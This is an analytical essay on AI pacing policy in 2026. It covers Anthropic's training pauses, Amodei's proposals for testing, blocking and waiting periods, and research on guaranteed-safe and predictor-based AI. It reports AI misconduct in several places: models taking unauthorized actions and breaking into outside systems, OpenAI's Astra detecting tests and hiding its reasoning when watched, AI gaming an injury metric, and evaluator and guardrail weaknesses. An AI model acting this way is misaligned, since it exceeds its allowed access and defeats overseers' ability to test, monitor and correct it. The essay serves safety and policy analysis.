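Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic needs to be near the front because leaders have more influence, though he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and so draws rivals into both races. He also considers the safety practices that Anthropic presents as the top "woefully inadequate";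 if he is right, rivals could copy all of them and still be dangerous.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five companies are building general AI and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company leaves. If that company stays and its example cuts each rival's risk to 1.5%, the total also falls to about 7.8%. But if its presence makes the others hurry and raises each rival's risk to 2.5%, the total rises to 11.4%.

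Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument for staying in the race rests largely on Amodei's judgement of Anthropic's influence. The known successes are mostly practices that let a company keep building, such as filters, frameworks and evaluators, so they are weaker evidence that rivals would copy a long, expensive pause.

### The promise to stop

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. This resembles an if-then commitment, but he has not said what evidence would change his mind. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or why he would notice if he were wrong.

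The condition is also very hard to meet, because Anthropic could fail to find a safe design for many years without having to conclude that the search was hopeless. A more useful promise would be to stop at a given level of capability unless the company had specific evidence of safety. The 2023 policy came closer to that than anything Anthropic promises now.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic has nevertheless paused some work when its policy did not clearly require it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of the riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its models broke into outside systems. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said it had also paused some work over safety concerns.

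In November Anthropic went further, and this time no incident had prompted it. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports.

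The third measure is an experimental delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks.

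The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress and assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. The figure is probably so small because researchers can keep finding better methods and use them when pretraining starts in January. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect because it would apply to successive AI models. He predicts that if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

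These figures measure lost speed, but Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its weights from theft and improve its models' alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Six weeks may be enough time to make a model noticeably harder to steal, but it is very unlikely to be enough to find a safe design for general AI.

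### How long one company can wait

Under version 3, if Anthropic delays because it is ahead, it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei puts American companies' lead over the major Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and their leads over one another are shorter. Anthropic's policy would therefore probably let it resume after a few months. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Anthropic has not published evidence that a solution is only months away, though someone who expects one that soon could reasonably think its lead is long enough.

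Many people inside the companies accept that no company can wait for long alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support when Amodei called for a slowdown that September, but Alberto reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping rejected it.

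One company can still show that a safeguard works and what it costs, which makes it harder for competitors to claim it can't be done. It can also give legislators a rule that somebody has already tried. Anthropic says its policy helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

But a company can change a promise it wrote itself. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and removed the general duty to pause before it had been tested at the higher safety levels. SB 53 would not necessarily have prevented this, because Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, and the law lets companies revise their frameworks. Amodei now says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and has proposed laws that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

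## Testing, power to block and a speed limit: Anthropic's legislative proposals of 2026

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 partly because it required disclosure and left the technical decisions to companies. Within 15 months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to let the government block dangerous models and to limit how quickly each generation of AI could help build the next. He set out these proposals in three essays published in June, September and November 2026.

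### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or become dangerous by itself. But it did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that they would produce the evidence for more precise rules.

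By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it posed a risk to banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon. He now compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet "high standards of safety". He said the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

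Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, with the June essay. The plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review.

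A government agency could intervene on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place

The agency could then fine the developer, block it from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offered this as one possible approach and said governments could begin with something lighter. It also suggested ways to limit the agency's power, such as requiring it to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

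The power to block is weaker than licensing, because a developer could release a model without approval unless the agency found a reason to block the release.

### When the evaluator cannot tell

OpenAI's Astra shows why the fourth ground may be hard to apply. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

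Anthropic's framework might not have stopped that release, because testers who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous have not found a significant risk. The agency could have intervened on the third ground if the testers had been given too little time or access, but more time does not necessarily help with a model that recognises tests. The burden of proof would then be on the government, although Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests that he wants it on the developer.

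An evaluator could also read "significant" quite differently. In the invented example at the beginning, a system that passed the regulator's test still had a 47% chance of being unsafe, which almost anyone would call a significant risk. The framework could in effect ban every general AI or restrict none, depending on whether the evaluator reasons this way or counts only positive evidence of danger.

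Companies would prefer lenient evaluators. Anthropic anticipated this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing its evaluator, but two good evaluators could still disagree about how to treat a risk they can't estimate. A law could settle that by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe and specifying what happens when nobody can estimate the probability.

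### OpenAI's rival framework

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law eight days before Anthropic did. The plan would eventually require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

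Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found that the plan's most important requirements depend on things that do not exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and there is no substantial pool of qualified auditors. The plan also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods and certify the auditors, which would probably take years, while Congress could override state laws immediately. The country might then lose working state laws before the federal system was ready.

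Much of this also applies to Anthropic's framework, but not all of it:

| What is missing from OpenAI's plan, according to Khan | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|
| Ways to measure loss of control and self-improvement | Also missing, though these are two of its four risks |
| A definition of the risks that trigger the rules | Partly supplied: it borrows from SB 53 and lists four kinds of incident, but "significant risk" has no number |
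| Qualified assessors | Also missing, which Anthropic admits; it proposes licensing and pooled funding |
| Working federal rules before state laws lapse | Mostly solved: states keep their powers unless the federal regime is at least as strict as the framework |
| Power to block a model | Included as an option |

The shortage of assessors may be the easiest gap to close. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could assess their models itself instead of creating a private industry to do it. Anthropic says a capable government agency would be ideal, but its plan would give developers six months from the law's enactment to engage an evaluator. That is probably long enough to sign a contract with an organisation such as METR, but very unlikely to be long enough to invent a reliable test for loss of control.

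Khan also objected to OpenAI's proposal to let a model go ahead when its evaluation is late. This is the reverse of normal precaution, and it would happen most often when evaluators were busiest. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic's plan has a better default because a missing evaluation would count as a violation. However, an evaluator could still meet the requirement by delivering an inconclusive report on time.

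### The employees' letter

In early June, Anthropic had also asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). At the end of July, employees across the industry made a similar request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that the world might need "the option to buy time" but lacked the technical and political tools to do so.

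The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after its release, when thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fist and Khan later put the number at more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. thezvi thought it attracted so many people because it asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing down without asking anyone to slow down yet. A researcher who thought the danger was still distant could therefore sign it as a precaution.

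It therefore supports an immediate slowdown less strongly than a reader might expect from the number of names. But it is good evidence that many people who do this work expect to need a slowdown. Developing the tools also wouldn't require a safe design, since a government can learn to count chips or monitor training runs without deciding which models are safe.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down in September

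In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further than the letter and called for slower progress immediately. One reason was that progress had accelerated since the summer as AI helped to build its successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. The models of 2026 can plan, cheat and deceive, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the extra time to fix weaknesses in their monitoring and containment, improve alignment, learn to see what is happening inside models, and develop tests that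 models cannot evade.

The argument is plausible, but it includes no test for when models become informative enough. In 2028 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 as bacteria and say that a slowdown had only just begun to make sense. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems too dangerous to experiment on, a year of research on current models would help with the easier problems but not the hardest ones. Amodei could still be right, since he claims only that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

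Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second is legally difficult because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Amodei wanted the government to provide limited exemptions for work on safety. A law that sets the pace for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

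### The five principles of November

Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz lists its five principles as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

The first would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". The June framework dealt mainly with release, which would have been too late to block a model that had escaped during a test.

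The third principle would require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic already does something like this voluntarily, but its experience with METR shows why a law might help. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the public version of their report, calling it proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of the September plan, and the November plan partly addresses it by adding the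 power to block.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle is the newest and most specific. Amodei does not want any company to let AI build its own successor without human involvement or understanding, but he accepts that companies have used AI for small parts of the work for years. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

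To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each new model takes 240 units of research. A company completes one unit a day with an old model, Model 0, two a day with Model 1, and four a day with Model 2. The company finishes Model 1 on day 0.

Without a wait, the company uses Model 1 from the start and finishes Model 2 on day 120. Model 3 then takes 60 days. With a 90-day wait, the company must keep using Model 0, so it completes 90 units by day 90. It then uses Model 1 for the other 150 units, which take 75 days, and finishes Model 2 on day 165. It works with Model 1 for the next 90 days and Model 2 for the last 15, and finishes Model 3 on day 270.

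| Illustration only | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 finished | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Model 2 finished | Day 120 | Day 127 | Day 150 | Day 165 |
| Model 3 finished | Day 180 | Day 194 | Day 240 | Day 270 |

Each 90-day wait delays the next model by only 45 days, because the company goes on working at half speed. In general, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* is the speed of research with the old model and *b* the speed with the new one. The delay is short when the new model is only slightly better and nearly as long as the wait when it is far better, which is sensible for a rule aimed at sudden acceleration.

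The formula stops working once a company can build a model in less time than the wait. If Model 3 doubled the speed again, Model 4 would take 30 days without a rule. With a 90-day wait, the company could build Model 4 in 60 days using Model 2, before it was allowed to use Model 3. Evaluators would then have two new models to study at once.

Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project tested the proposal in their own, more detailed model. They estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. They assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, and they described these assumptions as generous. They liked the idea but wanted a longer wait.

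Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* contrasts this with the much longer period Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer. He supposed that AI might need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half, although the real delays would be shorter if research continued during the waits.

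### What a clock can and cannot replace

An inspector can enforce a waiting period without knowing whether a model is safe. An embedded evaluator could check the company's records, which should show when training finished and what the model did afterwards. This is the main advantage of the fourth principle over the second, and it means Congress could adopt the fourth before anyone has reliable safety tests.

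The inspector would still have to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable. A company might train many slightly better models instead of a much better one and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Applying the wait to every new model, as Lifland's calculation does, would avoid most disputes over what counts as significant but would cause some needless delay. Companies could also disagree with inspectors about which work counts as improving capabilities, since a better way to make a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

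The wait would normally end on schedule, whether or not anyone had learned anything. To extend it, the agency would need a reason drawn from the same unfinished tests.

The fifth principle is meant to supply the missing condition. Common Dreams describes it as mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. Amodei had suggested something similar in September, that models above a certain level of capability should need evidence of specific safety properties before they could go on. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. With a lot of work, companies could probably provide evidence that their weights are hard to steal, but nobody today could provide evidence that a highly capable model would never turn on people.

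Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that regulators would accept bad evidence under this plan. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The arguments would be complicated, the commercial pressure to approve them would be strong, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company's methods might also be stolen before it builds anything an auditor would reject.

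Westover prefers limits that don't require judging whether AI is safe. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another would cap the computing power they use for that research, perhaps at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Like compute ceilings, these rules would also hold back harmless research, and they would need a condition for lifting them. Westover's condition is an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, so proof of safety would still be necessary but no longer urgent.

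I would not treat the two approaches as rivals.

Congress could start with a fixed wait or a cap, which officials can enforce now, and add safety thresholds as researchers work out how to measure them. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models for a similar reason. He expects the government's decisions to be contested and often poor, but thinks companies would be worse judges of their own risks.

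### Critics who want a ban

Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and pointed to the ban that he and Bernie Sanders had proposed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

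Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The first reason counts against an American pause only if China does not join it. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his case depends on the benefits of going ahead and on his unexplained confidence that a safe design is achievable.

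### Regulatory capture

The Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) says that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts his argument in September that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed frontier AI could end humanity. The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories keep new competitors out of the market.

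Anthropic has something to gain from these proposals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* points out that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the business of the large American companies. But the June framework would exempt any developer below its revenue and spending thresholds, so a start-up would not need to hire lawyers until it was very large. The waiting period would also do the most harm to whichever company had the best model, which is often Anthropic.

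Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agreed with much of the essay, said that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. This was much weaker than what Amodei asked for a month later. He has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggested that this would be easy to check by writing the strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

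Part of the argument with Sacks was over whether ordinary product liability could make a safety law unnecessary. Amodei wants to keep liability and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, but he does not think lawsuits are enough.

### Whether China would catch up

Trump dismissed the September proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by tightening export controls on chips.

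ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American companies. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *How to pace the US frontier*. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on automated research would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it.

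On these figures, even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to five months would fit within a lead of six or seven months, though with little to spare. The slowdown of many years that Lifland thinks is necessary would not fit, so it would require China's agreement. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would not limit what either country builds.

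## Research on safe designs first: Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI

Amodei wants companies to use a slowdown mainly to improve the kind of AI they already build. Other researchers would rather develop a kind that is safe by design, and hold back riskier systems until the safe kind works. John McGinnis argued early on for funding such research instead of regulation, and Stuart Russell hopes his licensing rule would push companies towards it.

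Sotala and Yampolskiy called this idea differential progress. It is better known as differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, and it means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and a reliable safeguard is six years away. To have the safeguard first, a government could double the pace of work on it so that it takes three years, delay the dangerous AI by more than two years, or combine a smaller speedup with a shorter delay.

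McGinnis relied on the funding boost alone, which works only if the money speeds up the research enough. Bengio argued in 2024 for doing both. He was willing to have the cure for cancer come a bit later if researchers used the time to learn how to control the risks.

Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that it can be hard to tell which work is protective. For example, software that proves theorems can check that a program is safe, but it can also help people build more capable AI.

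### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark were among the 17 authors. The guarantee would come from three components. Suppose that an AI system decides which orders a company's DNA-making machines will accept:

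- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Here it might require that each accepted order has less than a one in a million chance of helping someone make a dangerous pathogen.
- The *world model* predicts the effects of each decision. Here it would describe how DNA sequences relate to disease.
- The *verifier* uses the world model to check whether a decision meets the specification, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that other people can check.

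Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because its decisions take effect only if the verifier approves them. Finding a proof is hard, but an untrusted AI could do it, because a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

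### How much a bound allows

A bound of one in a million per decision still permits about 1,000 failures in a billion decisions. People might accept that many mistakes from software that reads medical scans, but they could not accept even one escape from human control. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion decisions, the bound would have to be one in 100 billion per decision.

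A regulator should therefore set the limit for a whole deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. A shorter period also gives the verifier less to check.

The bound is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a perfect proof will stay safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million, the minimum probability of staying safe for a million steps is about 37%.

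### When the world model is wrong

Critics might say that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if events stopped matching the predictions. The switch would help with errors that appear gradually but would come too late if the first sign of an error was a catastrophe.

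"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be too. This doesn't show that a world model good enough for verification is possible. A hostile AI only has to predict the results of the plan it carries out, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

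People are probably the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a program that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a general AI. They would instead have the verifier consider a range of things each person might do and check that the system is safe in every case. A wider range gives a safer result, but a very wide one would rule out almost every useful action, since somebody could misuse nearly anything.

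Their last reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. I think this is the best argument for the approach. A company that reports only test results is also assuming that ordinary use will resemble the tests, but a regulator may have to identify that assumption on its own.

### When nobody can define harm

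A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice cannot be as precise as a specification for a DNA machine, because the effect of advice depends on too many facts to list and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could specify something easier to measure instead, but a powerful AI might satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. For example, an AI told to minimise recorded injuries could discourage people from recording them.

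Bengio described a similar problem in 2024. Safety rules work if an AI can easily reach its goal without breaking any reasonable reading of them. If the goal and the rules conflict, the AI will probably look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do. Legislatures keep amending laws to close the loopholes companies find, but they may not get many chances to do so with a superintelligence.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that AI can help people write and criticise specifications, and that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the AI should do. The second point is a fair defence when the approach is compared with its rivals, but it doesn't help a regulator who must approve or refuse a general AI.

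The approach is much stronger for narrow jobs. Engineers already write safety specifications for drones and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to specify DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips with location limits or a remote off switch. Aguirre wants chips like these for enforcing a compute ceiling. The first use of Guaranteed Safe AI in regulation may therefore be to restrain AI systems that have no guarantee themselves.

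### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to fund a general-purpose method of producing AI with such guarantees, but its *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. The programme's leaders dropped it in late 2025 while they were still choosing who would do the work, according to an interview ARIA (2025) published that November.

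ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, and now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. It wants large groups of AI agents to use these tools to produce software and other products, along with proofs that the products work correctly. As evidence of what agents can do, ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

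Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme. In January 2026 he said that the science needed to rely on advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides", according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He did not say that guarantees were impossible, but this is a discouraging forecast from one of the approach's main advocates.

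### A predictor without goals

Bengio and 12 co-authors proposed a different kind of safe design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Companies now train models to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and then reward them for answers people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that no engineer chose.

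*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, hopes to avoid this. Before training, software would separate facts from claims. If a company claims on its website that a pill cures cancer, the software would record as fact only that the company made the claim on a certain date. The model would have to estimate the probability that the pill works. Only evidence such as direct measurements and mathematical proofs would count as established fact. The model would learn to explain why people write what they do, and should have less reason to copy their goals.

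The training would also never reward a model for what happens after it gives an answer, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will fail, and the prediction causes a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded the model because the prediction came true, it might learn to cause the events it predicts. Scientist AI would instead train on a fixed set of data. The bank's failure could enter the data for a later model, but only as one more event to explain.

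The finished system would answer questions with probabilities. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says it might not reveal everything it knows, but it would not lie. Dalrymple and colleagues had already listed an earlier version of Bengio's idea as one way to build a world model, so the two programmes could support each other.

### Using the predictor to check agents

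In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Suppose an agent is about to update the software at a power station. Scientist AI might put the chance of a blackout at one in 200 with the update and one in 100,000 without it. The guardrail would compare the two figures and block the update.

Mila, the Quebec AI institute where LawZero began, lists research on a more cautious guardrail. The guardrail would search for alarming theories that still fit the evidence and use them to set an upper bound on the probability of harm. The research left open problems that must be solved before such a guardrail is practical.

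Small risks can also add up. Suppose the chance of a disaster starts at one in a million and each approved action raises it by 1% of its current value. After 1,000 approved actions, the chance is about 2%, although no single action looked dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that anyone who deploys the system must show how the risk of each answer relates to the total risk.

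The guardrail must also understand what the agent is doing. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio saying it must be "at least as smart" as the agent. A policy of developing safe designs first would therefore require a predictor as capable as the next generation of agents before companies built those agents. But even if the predictor is safe on its own, someone could use it as part of an agent. If it were stolen, research meant to be protective would have helped the thief build something dangerous.

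### How strong the safety case is

The main theorem in the safety case bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous model. All the models that a developer could start with fall into groups whose members score about equally well on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous models in any group, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous model is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

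The theorem is easy to prove, but it is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training would give no reward for causing harm. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require a model to underestimate the danger in many cases that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 errors before the chatbot seriously harmed 100 users. If 1% of models made each error, and the errors were independent, one model in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

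The figure depends heavily on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. A model that underrated psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of the possible models had that blind spot, *R* would be at least 1%, no matter how many errors the harm required.

Tests could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous models, but they cannot alone show that *R* is small. Bengio and colleagues admit this and say that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. They have not yet specified a complete algorithm for separating facts from claims. The model might also have beliefs that it cannot put into words.

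LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the predictor.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had a detailed theory but had apparently published no measurements of a working Scientist AI. In July it had about 40 employees and hoped to have 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate Scientist AI's main components at scale.

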